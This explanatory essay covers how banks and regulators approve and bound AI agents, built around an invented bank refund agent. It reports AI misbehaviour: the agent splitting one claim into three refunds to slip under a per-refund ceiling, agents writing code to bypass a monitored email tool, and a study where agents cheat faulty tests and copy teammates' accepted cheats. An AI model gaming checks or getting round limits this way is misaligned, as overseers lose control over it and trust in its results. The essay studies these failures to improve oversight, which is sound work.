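# Governing systems whose behaviour cannot be fully predicted at design time, and the division between product and governance functions

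## How organisations approve a system before release, and what changes when the system is an agent

In pre-release approval, an organisation examines a new software system and decides whether to use it and on what conditions. Two groups usually take part. The *product team* builds, releases and runs the system, and their employer judges them by the value it delivers, such as claims settled or staff time saved. The *governance function*, made up of risk, compliance, legal, security-review and audit staff, assesses the system and can object to its use. Firms keep the two apart mainly so that nobody approves their own work.

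Reviewers approve a system at *design time*, the period before release, but they are judging how it will behave at *run time*, the period in which it is working. They approve it for certain purposes and conditions, with certain permissions and within a certain range of performance, which together are its *assessed limits*. A *permission* here means what the system is technically able and allowed to do, which may be wider than the purpose the reviewers had in mind. The approval applies only within the assessed limits, and reviewers have not judged whether the system is acceptable outside them.

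This arrangement suits a program that follows steps its programmers wrote better than it suits an *agent*. An agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and computer instructions) chooses and carries out a sequence of actions with tools to complete a task.

### The approval sequence

Banks have one of the most detailed written versions of the approval procedure, because they have long relied on statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. The main British text is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024. It covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

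The developers begin with a statement of purpose and design objectives, which are targets for things like accuracy and stability. They build the model and test it against those targets. Some tests use past data from a variety of market conditions, and others use plausible future scenarios. They also vary the inputs to find the range of conditions in which the model performs acceptably, called its "operating boundaries". They then write all this up in enough detail for an outside expert to understand how the model works and reproduce its results.

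Validators who took no part in the development and have no stake in whether the model goes ahead then review it. They examine the theory, the data and the developers' evidence, and run further tests where they see a need. Supervisors use the term *effective challenge* for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a system changed. The validators make a recommendation to whoever can approve the model, often a committee. The approver may set conditions, such as limits on where the bank can use the model.

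After release, the bank compares the model's performance with thresholds set during development. Validators periodically check whether their earlier findings still hold. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects this revalidation to be generally less detailed than the first review, and more frequent for more important models. A material change to the model requires new testing and review.

American supervisors describe a similar sequence in looser terms. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and sets no enforceable standards. Under the guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent business need may use the model earlier if it gives closer attention to the model's weaknesses and considers limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

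The later checks in both countries are largely meant to catch *drift*, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or surroundings after its assessment. For example, when borrowers' habits or economic conditions change, a model that predicted defaults well in one year can predict them badly three years later. Drift tends to build up over months, so periodic review can catch it.

The procedure also works better because a credit model can do very little. It receives an application and returns a number, which may be bad, but it cannot write to the applicant or move money. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, notes that many older rule-based and single-task systems behaved predictably once in use.

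### What is different about an agent

A conventional refund program checks the date of the payment, then the amount, then the type of merchant, and issues or refuses the refund. Every branch is in the code, so a patient reviewer can list them all, even if there are many. The program takes the same branch each time it receives the same input.

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, and proposes an action, such as looking up an account. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The model reads the updated record and proposes the next action, and this repeats until the model ends the task. The sequence of steps an agent takes on one task is its *execution path*. No programmer writes this sequence in advance, and it is not complete until the agent has finished.

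Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent may follow different paths on different runs of the same task, taking anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. They add that the steps affect one another, because what the agent reads early on becomes part of the model's later input. Chance in the model's output is only one of several reasons why people cannot fully predict an agent's behaviour, but it is enough to leave a reviewer with no single fixed behaviour to inspect.

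Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they might do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital-economy regulator, IMDA, separates an agent's "action-space" from its "autonomy". The action-space is the range of actions available to the agent, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how freely the agent decides what to do within that range, which depends on its instructions and how often a person must approve its actions. For example, an agent that can search every file in a company on its own initiative but cannot change them has considerable autonomy and a small action-space.

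Mills complains that vendors use "agentic" as a sales term for old rule-based workflows with little autonomy. Use of real agents is growing too. In one 2026 industry survey, more than half of the financial firms were piloting or using agents, whereas related surveys two years earlier had found almost none. Most of these deployments were narrow and had human oversight.

Reviewers can partly adapt their tests to agents. IMDA recommends testing the final answer and the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order and asks for human approval when it should. Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, testers should also run the same case many times to look for rare behaviour that would do serious harm.

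A company can decide in advance which tasks to give an agent. Dayos, a Singapore automation firm in the IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request before its agent went live. The firm asked how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. This is sensible practice, but it is still a design-time judgement about types of request, made before anyone has seen what steps the agent takes to complete them.

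At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants said that their traditional way of validating models would not be sustainable as agents multiplied. That method depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they no longer thought workable for the more complex systems. They wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These firms have an interest in quicker approvals, since some participants also said that cautious risk staff may be holding up AI projects. But supervisors have similar doubts about the rules. The Federal Reserve leaves generative and agentic AI out of its new guidance because they are too novel and fast-moving, so an American bank must work out for itself which controls an agent needs. Seers (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic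 AI*, reported a June speech in which the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, conceded that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

### An invented example: the bank's dispute agent

In this invented example, a bank builds an agent to handle payment disputes, where a customer says a charge was wrong. The agent can read account records, email customers and issue refunds of up to £200. Its stated purpose is to settle small, clear disputes and pass the rest to staff.

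The bank follows the approval sequence properly. The product team writes the purpose statement, builds the agent and runs it on 3,000 test cases. The agent completes them all without breaking a rule. The governance function reads the documents, questions the test design and adds some test cases of its own. It then approves the agent for a year, after which it will review the agent again. One condition of the approval is the £200 ceiling, which the payment software enforces.

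Once released, the agent handles 100,000 cases a month at about 20 actions a case, or two million actions a month. The whole test set is less than one day of the agent's work. Staff could not check every action either. At ten seconds each, that would take more than 5,500 hours a month, the working time of about 35 employees. Breeden said in the same speech, as Seers reported, that a human check on every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

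An ordinary case runs like this. A customer writes that a gym charged her £35 after she had cancelled her membership.

1. The agent reads her message and her account record, including the disputed payment, earlier payments to the gym and any past disputes (six actions).
2. It compares the facts with the bank's dispute rules, which are in its instructions, and concludes that it needs proof of the cancellation (two actions).
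3. It drafts and sends an email asking for the proof (two actions).
4. It reads her reply, compares the cancellation date with the payment date and goes back to the rules (three actions).
5. It checks that nobody has already refunded the payment, issues £35 and confirms that the money has reached her account (three actions).
6. It drafts an email explaining the result, checks the draft against the record, sends it and ends the task (four actions).

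That makes 20 actions, all of a kind that the reviewers had pictured. The test set contained hundreds of cases much like it.

Suppose a customer made a single card payment of £540 to a hotel that closed before he arrived and never refunded him. The agent reads the account, asks for the booking and receives an invoice that lists three nights at £180 each. In testing, the agent had passed claims of this size to staff. This time it follows the invoice and treats each night as a separate claim. It issues three refunds of £180, emails the customer to say that the bank has settled his dispute, and ends the task.

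Every step was within the agent's permissions. It may read accounts and send emails, and each refund was below £200. The £200 ceiling is a *runtime control*, a check outside the agent that allows, blocks or refers an action before it takes effect. It worked as programmed, checking each refund separately. The reviewers had taken "up to £200" to mean the most the agent could pay out on a case, and no test had shown them otherwise. As a result, the bank paid £540 without a person looking at the claim. The customer may well have been owed the money, but nobody had assessed an agent that could settle claims of £540, or of £5,400 if an invoice has enough lines.

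Redrafting the limit as a ceiling per case would fix only this instance. In a conventional program, three refunds on one claim could happen only if somebody had written code that allowed it, and a reviewer could have found that code. Here the route arose from an invoice while the agent was working, and the next one may have nothing to do with refunds. Kaptein and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. The dispute agent takes both steps in practically every case. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so it does not show how often such combinations occur, but it does establish that a check on single actions can miss them.

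The bank might not find out about the hotel claim. The customer has his money and no reason to complain. The log shows three ordinary refunds. The product team tracks how many disputes are settled and what each one costs, and the case went well by those measures. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles allow a bank to leave routine monitoring to a model's owners, users or developers, while validators consider whether that monitoring is adequate. If the governance function in the example waits for its yearly review, the agent will have handled 1.2 million cases by then.

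Suppose a compliance officer finds the three refunds in the second week. She can object, but the product team controls the off switch and has little reason to use it while its results are excellent. *Decision rights* are the assignment of who may approve, widen, pause, stop or restart a system, and the approval file records only who approved the agent. It doesn't show whose job it was to notice the refunds or who could have stopped the agent that afternoon.

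## What it means to say that a system's behaviour cannot be fully predicted

The bank in the example could truthfully say that nobody can fully predict what its dispute agent will do, and it might mean any of six things. The agent may treat the same claim differently on different days. It may have more possible execution paths than anyone can list. Its surroundings may change, for instance when fraudsters turn up. The agent itself may change after an update. Other agents may influence it. Or, because it works towards a goal, it may find a route that its designers never considered. Testing works well for some of these and badly for others.

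Kaptein and colleagues trace the problem to five properties of agents. The dispute agent has already illustrated two of them. It can act differently on the same task (non-determinism), and its paths vary in length. A third is dynamic tool use, which means the model chooses its tools, their order and their inputs as it works.

An agent that can write and run code can modify itself. For example, it could write its own small program for sending email and so bypass the email tool that the firm monitors. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues thought that most agents in companies did not yet have this much freedom.

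The remaining property is interaction between agents. Suppose an investment bank has an advisory agent and a trading agent, and its rules bar certain information from passing between the two sides. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help with a task. The reply may contain information that bears on the deal, and the advisory agent would then hold both that information and the restricted data. Neither agent broke a rule on its own, and a reviewer would have to see both execution paths to notice the breach.

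### What a clean test establishes

An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down next year, but it can predict roughly how many. The same is true of a system whose individual outputs vary but occur with stable frequencies.

Ordinary software already behaves like this. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) observed that software does not wear out and that its faults are present from the start. It fails at irregular times because inputs from the outside world arrive irregularly and some of them trigger a fault. Butler and Finelli therefore treated each input as having a fixed probability of causing a failure. In an agent, the language model's own variation adds another source of chance, but testers can handle both together as long as the overall probability of failure stays constant.

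The bank's agent completed 3,000 test cases without breaking a rule. If it breaks a rule with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean test to be the p at which this chance falls to 5%. That p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n formula to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. It works well when n is above 30.

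With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the violation rate is one in 1,000 cases, or about 100 violations a month at the agent's monthly volume of 100,000 cases. The true number could be zero. But an agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 cases has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and would then commit about ten violations a month.

Even this modest guarantee requires the tests to resemble real use. If none of the 3,000 cases included an invoice with several lines, the bank cannot infer anything about the hotel claim from the clean result. The cases must also be independent. If a tester writes 50 typical complaints and rewords each of them 60 times, the resulting 3,000 cases provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate claims would. The bank also cannot count the 60,000 or so actions in the test as 60,000 trials, because the actions within a case depend on one another.

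The testers also have to recognise a violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, recommends that whenever a study reports no adverse effects, reviewers ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. An automatic checker that compared each refund with the £200 ceiling would have passed the hotel claim, so running more tests with it would only have produced more clean results.

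### How far more testing can go

To support a claim that violations average no more than one a month, the bank would need about 300,000 cases without a violation, or three months of the agent's normal work. It could plausibly run that many with simulated customers. The number of possible paths does not prevent this, because a sample can estimate how often something happens without covering every way it could happen. But a sample can easily miss a rare path that does a great deal of damage.

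Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see a failure in a system where even one would be intolerable. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, the sort of figure aircraft designers work to. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less than one might hope. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, repairs cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six versions. Extending this trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach the reliability required of life-critical software, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Finding the last of these faults would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing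 at a thousand times the program's normal speed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering evidence from redundancy and good engineering practice. They found that all the evidence combined could still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some uses required. People have since quoted them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied this and said that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. They added that faster computers had made much larger tests feasible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the test set-up and the method of judging the answers were trustworthy.

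These papers therefore give good reason not to rely on tests alone for an agent that could do something irreversible on a large scale. They are a weak argument against a refund agent, because a bank can tolerate a few wrong refunds a month and can test whether the agent meets that standard.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers make the stronger claim that verifying an agent is mathematically impossible. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1951 about what programs do rather than how their code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have a particular behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

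Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this line of reasoning to agents that can run code. They imagine an agent that starts one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a second, dangerous program. Whether the agent does harm then depends on whether the first program finishes. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can answer that question for all programs. So no algorithm can predict, for every agent and every input, whether the agent will run something dangerous.

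Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always gives the right answer for every program. It does not prevent anyone from verifying a particular program, such as a conventional refund program, or from building a cautious checking tool that never passes an unsafe program, provided its users accept that it will also reject some safe ones. The theorem also has no bearing on how often an agent will fail in practice, which the 3/n rule addresses.

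The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. Franco and Gershenson show that with limits on both, and on what the agent can read, an algorithm can in principle decide whether an agent is safe. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For a large agent, this is nearly as discouraging as if the problem were impossible to solve, though it is again a worst-case result.

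Researchers disagree about what follows. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers should build guarantees into a system's architecture instead of trying to establish them afterwards for an arbitrary model. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so the impossibility does not follow automatically. The dispute hardly affects the bank, because its agent cannot run arbitrary code and software that compares a refund with £200 does not have to predict what any program will do.

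### Changes after the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Butler and Finelli noted that if it varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing.

The agent's failure rate can change when its surroundings change, even if the agent itself does not. Suppose people learn that the bank automatically pays large hotel claims if the invoice has enough lines. Such claims, once rare, start arriving every day. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe attackers who watch an agent's responses, learn where its boundaries are and write requests that stay just inside them. A failure rate estimated from ordinary customers is nearly useless for predicting failures with such attackers, because a fault that affects one ordinary claim in 10,000 can affect every claim from someone who has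 found it.

The agent may also change because its supplier updates the language model or an engineer rewords the instructions. Marín and Chaudhary stress that an agent's pattern of actions can shift in this way while it remains fully authorised and the firm's own code stays the same. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42%, and the decline typically began after 73 interactions. Because this was a simulation, it does not show how quickly agents in real firms deteriorate.

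A test result describes one version of an agent under one set of conditions. The bank can repeat the test after an update or under conditions it expects, such as a wave of claims after an airline fails, but not in response to a change that nobody has told it about.

### Routes the designers did not consider

The dispute agent was supposed to settle disputes, and it settled one by issuing three refunds of £180. If the bank responded by allowing only one refund per case, the agent might open a new case for each remaining night. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) write that a person whose request is refused usually reads the error message and stops, while an agent may keep trying. Their company sells controls for agents, but the contrast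 is fair.

This is different from random variation. Most random mistakes don't help an agent finish its task, but an agent searching for a way to finish may find a gap in a rule because the gap is useful. This can happen even when the agent understands the task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that agents trying to beat a test often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, and that most of them carried on.

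Testing can reveal an unwanted route but cannot prove that none exists. A clean result is evidence only about the routes that the testers gave the agent a reason to take. Testers can make a test more demanding by giving the agent a task that it cannot complete honestly and observing what it does.

### When agents see one another's work

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used impossible tasks of this kind to study how agents affect one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions before running it. Most agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

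Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited code that singled out particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent therefore either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the fault. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the test's wrong answer.

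When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A reviewer could easily have thought that sentence routine and harmless. Of 68 single agents that saw the sentence but nothing else from the team set-up, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record but not the sentence, four cheated.

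Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Another experiment added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

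Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The share was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents in the network posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after those three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record was labelled "accepted", compared with 20% when it had no label.

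The pattern resembles findings about people, who are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it and get approval. Vaid thinks the "accepted" label works as a kind of permission. Vaid also considers a simpler explanation, that agents saw in the record a method that worked. Both are probably involved, because the label made a large difference, but most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

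One exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Another was the second problem in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The tasks were unusual because they made honest success impossible, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore don't imply that 94% of a bank's agents would start breaking rules.

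The result still matters for approval, because a reviewer who tested these agents one at a time would have measured 7%, while the same model with the same rule against cheating reached 94% when the record changed. Franco and Gershenson make the theoretical point that agents provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. Testing is still useful, but the reviewer has to test the group, with its shared records and messages, because a single agent's rate does not carry over to the group. For example, if the bank let its dispute agents consult past settlements, a hotel claim marked "resolved" could become a precedent.

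Adding a second agent to check the first raises a similar difficulty. Butler and Finelli considered a system in which three versions of a program vote on each answer. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Two agents built on the same language model share the same training, so a bank has little reason to assume that they will make different mistakes.

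### Employees are unpredictable too

Banks have always relied on people whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. A bank limits what a new clerk can sign for, has a supervisor check some of the work and acts when something goes wrong. It does not ask for proof that the clerk will never approve a bad refund. If these controls are good enough for clerks, it is reasonable to ask why an agent should meet a higher standard.

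Unpredictability alone is not a reason for the bank to refuse an agent, because the bank already employs people whose behaviour it cannot fully predict. In some respects an agent is easier to assess than a person. The bank can run it on thousands of cases before giving it any real work, repeat a case as often as it likes, and record every action the agent takes.

But much of what keeps clerks in line does not apply to the agent. A clerk can lose a job or a reputation, and usually knows it. Working speed also limits the damage one clerk can do. If 200 clerks shared the 100,000 monthly cases and one of them misread the rule on hotel claims, the error would be confined to that clerk's 500 cases. If the agent consistently misreads the rule, every hotel claim is at risk. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* makes the broader point that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient.

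Managers also know from long experience that a tired clerk skips checks and a dishonest one may favour a friend, and they have designed controls around such habits. They have much less experience with agents, whose mistakes can be strange by human standards. So the bank can limit agents' authority and supervise them, as it does with staff, but it cannot assume that the same limits and amount of supervision will be enough.

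### Setting bounds without predicting behaviour

Even if a bank cannot predict what an agent will do, it can know some things the agent cannot do. An agent without permission to change a customer's address will not change one, whatever steps it takes. Kaptein and colleagues accept that access control, which removes a type of action altogether, is genuine enforcement, whereas an instruction to the model only makes the action less likely. Oswal and Cadeddu add that even a well-intentioned agent needs limits on its authority, because that authority depends on how the firm has set the agent up and not on the model's intentions.

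A bound can also limit losses from behaviour that nobody foresaw. The £200 ceiling did not do this, because it put no limit on the number of refunds. Suppose the payment software also stopped all refunds by the agent once they reached £50,000 in a day. The bank still could not predict which claims the agent would get wrong, or why, but it would know the most it could lose in refunds in a day. The 3/n rule cannot provide such a maximum, because it bounds the likely rate of violations and not the cost of each one.

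Software can enforce a bound on money because it can count money. It is less able to enforce a requirement such as treating customers fairly or not misleading them, because no simple check can recognise every unfair decision or misleading email. Bounds on single actions also allow harmful combinations, such as a database read followed by an email to someone outside the bank, and checks that consider the agent's earlier steps can prevent only some of these. If the agent can write and run code, the bank must also prevent the agent from bypassing the software that enforces the bound.

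Tight bounds also make a system less useful. An agent that can do nothing will never break a rule, as Kaptein and colleagues note, but it will not settle any disputes either. With a daily limit of £50,000, the bank would have to leave some honest customers waiting on a busy day. Raising the limit to avoid this would also raise the amount the bank could lose to a fault that its tests missed.

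## What the assessed limits are, and what counts as going beyond them

A daily refund limit caps the bank's losses but does not define what the agent is for. The reviewers approved the agent to settle small, clear disputes, and somebody has to decide whether a £540 hotel claim is one. Regulators of other technologies have had to write down limits of this kind for years, and have chosen to fix different things.

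### How four fields write down a limit

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's *intended purpose* largely determines whether it is "high-risk". The intended purpose is the use the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. High-risk systems must meet stricter requirements and undergo a *conformity assessment*, which checks before release that they meet those requirements.

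Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed as suitable for almost anything has a purpose that includes the high-risk uses, so a provider cannot exclude those uses by keeping its description that vague. Excluding them in the terms of service does not help if the sales material promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, even once final.

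A system's intended purpose does not specify each step it may take. For example, a provider could accurately describe the dispute agent's purpose without stating how many refunds it may issue on one claim.

A bank's model approval also starts with a purpose, and adds numerical performance thresholds. The Federal Reserve warns that even an accurate model can be high-risk if staff misapply it. A bank that wants to extend a model beyond its original use should consider analysing the new use and reviewing whether its existing controls are enough. These limits cover the model's inputs, its outputs and what staff do with them. They barely cover actions by the model itself, because the guidance defines a model as a method for producing quantitative estimates.

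Automated vehicles have more concrete limits. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. The domain can be narrow. According to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service*, California's 2021 permit for the robotaxi company Cruise covered surface streets in parts of San Francisco, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and in weather no worse than light rain and fog.

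An approved domain can also be very wide. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the domain that California had approved for Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, by November 2025. That domain covers all types of road, including freeways, at every speed limit and at any hour, in all weather except when snow or ice widely covers the road.

California also requires the manufacturer to build the limit into the car. Under the *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for driverless cars, the manufacturer must certify that its design makes the cars incapable of driving themselves outside the domain. It must also describe how a car will react if a change in conditions puts it outside the domain. Because a domain describes the car's surroundings and not its driving, the manufacturer separately certifies that it has designed the car to obey traffic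 law.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a medical device for particular *indications for use*, meaning the condition it diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. These indications restrict how the manufacturer may market the device more than how doctors may use it. For example, if the FDA cleared a program for flagging suspected strokes on adults' head scans, the manufacturer could not market it for children. A doctor could still use it on a child, because the FDA generally leaves medical judgement to doctors.

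None of the four describes an acceptable sequence of actions. This hardly matters for a credit model or a program that reads scans, because each produces one result at a time. A car acts in sequence, but traffic law already prescribes in detail how it should behave. The dispute agent has only the bank's dispute rules, which were enough for clerks because they would never have thought of treating one hotel stay as three claims.

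### Five ways of leaving the limits

The agent can produce a bad outcome while staying within its limits. Reviewers expected mistakes such as wrongly rejecting a £35 claim, and the bank need worry only if such mistakes become more common than the reviewers accepted. Departures from the limits take five forms, and the bank would need different evidence to notice each.

The agent may act without permission. For example, it might use an employee's password found in a case note to change a customer's address. The bank can define this breach in advance and look for it in the access log. If the software blocked the change, the agent would have stayed within its limits, though the attempt would still deserve a reviewer's attention. IMDA uses "unauthorised actions" more broadly, to include cases where company policy required the agent to ask a person for approval and it did not, even if nothing in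 the software stopped it.

A permitted action may also fall outside the agent's purpose. Suppose a customer disputing a gym payment says she is short of money and asks whether she could have a larger overdraft. The agent reads her account and emails her that she should qualify. It is allowed to read accounts and email customers, but it is now giving opinions on credit. The access log would look normal, so somebody would have to read the email to notice the problem.

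In the hotel case, the agent went beyond its assessed limits through a harmful sequence of actions that were each permitted. It was still settling a dispute, but its three refunds together exceeded what anyone had approved. IMDA describes a related danger, in which an early error grows as later steps build on it, such as when an agent invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little. A checker has to look at the whole case to find either problem.

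Drift may not be visible even then. Suppose the agent passed 20% of cases to staff during testing but only 12% six months later, partly because its supplier updated the language model and partly because merchants now write their invoices differently. Each decision could look defensible to someone reading the file. The change appears only in the totals, and the bank can recognise it only if someone recorded the original 20%.

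Finally, people may widen the system's use or autonomy in small steps that no one reviews. The product team might raise the refund ceiling by 10% a month because the results are good. After a year the ceiling would be about £628, and the agent would be permitted to pay the £540 hotel claim in a single refund. Over the same year the team might also add subscription disputes and drop a staff check that seemed to slow things down.

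*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authority creep" and describes it as one of the dominant failures in practice. It quotes an account of how this happens in financial firms: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". The paper gives no figures for how common the problem is, and it proposes a technical remedy. Still, the account is plausible, because each step is too small to seem worth a review. Waymo's domain also grew, from parts of two counties in 2021 to much of California in 2025, but the company had to apply to the DMV for each new area.

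### When a change calls for a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a new assessment is needed because the modified system is in effect a new one, which the old assessment does not cover.

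The rule applies only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that most agents fall under the Act without necessarily being high-risk, and a refund agent probably isn't high-risk. But the Act's high-risk list includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, so an agent that regularly advised on overdrafts could come close to that category if the bank served customers in the EU. The EU has postponed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

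Some changes clearly meet the test. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources staff then use the system to choose employees for promotion. They also feed it attendance and performance records and add a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be substantial if the first assessment did not anticipate them.

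Schnurr's other versions of the case are harder. In one, staff use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, so different people get interviews although nobody has touched the code or the training data. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. Whether either change is substantial depends heavily on what the provider wrote in the first assessment.

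According to *Update Opacity* (2026), a system's intended purpose changes when the system moves from supporting a person's decision to making the decision automatically. By this standard, a bank that removes a staff check on a high-risk agent could need a new assessment, even if removing the check took one click.

#### Changes agreed in advance

A full reassessment after every update would be slow and could discourage a provider from fixing faults. The AI Act therefore makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43(4), a change is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

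American medical device law has a more developed version of this idea. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

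For example, the maker of the stroke program might plan to retrain it every year on new scans and release each new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one. The maker could not use the plan to turn the program into a tumour detector, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

A similar plan for the bank's dispute agent might allow the product team to adopt a new language model after rerunning the 3,000 test cases and adding some tasks that the agent cannot complete honestly. It might also allow one increase in the refund ceiling, to £250. Any further increase, or any new type of dispute, would go back to the governance function. The plan would defend well against authority creep, provided it compares each change with the original approval. If it compared each month's ceiling with the previous month's, a series of 10% increases could still pass.

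*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies the approach to credit agents that modify themselves. The language model stays fixed, and only the software around it can change. Code enforces the bounds on those changes, and each change must pass a gate before deployment. A log records what the gate admits and rejects. The design has no mechanism for monitoring bias, and the test data included no protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity. Any plan of this kind protects only the qualities its tests measure, so the gate could not have detected a change that made the agents' credit decisions less fair.

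A company can also follow its plan and still cause trouble in somebody else's system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the scoring program recalibrates it under an agreed plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program now receives scores outside the range on which its own vendor validated it, and may get worse at detecting patients in decline even though nobody has modified it.

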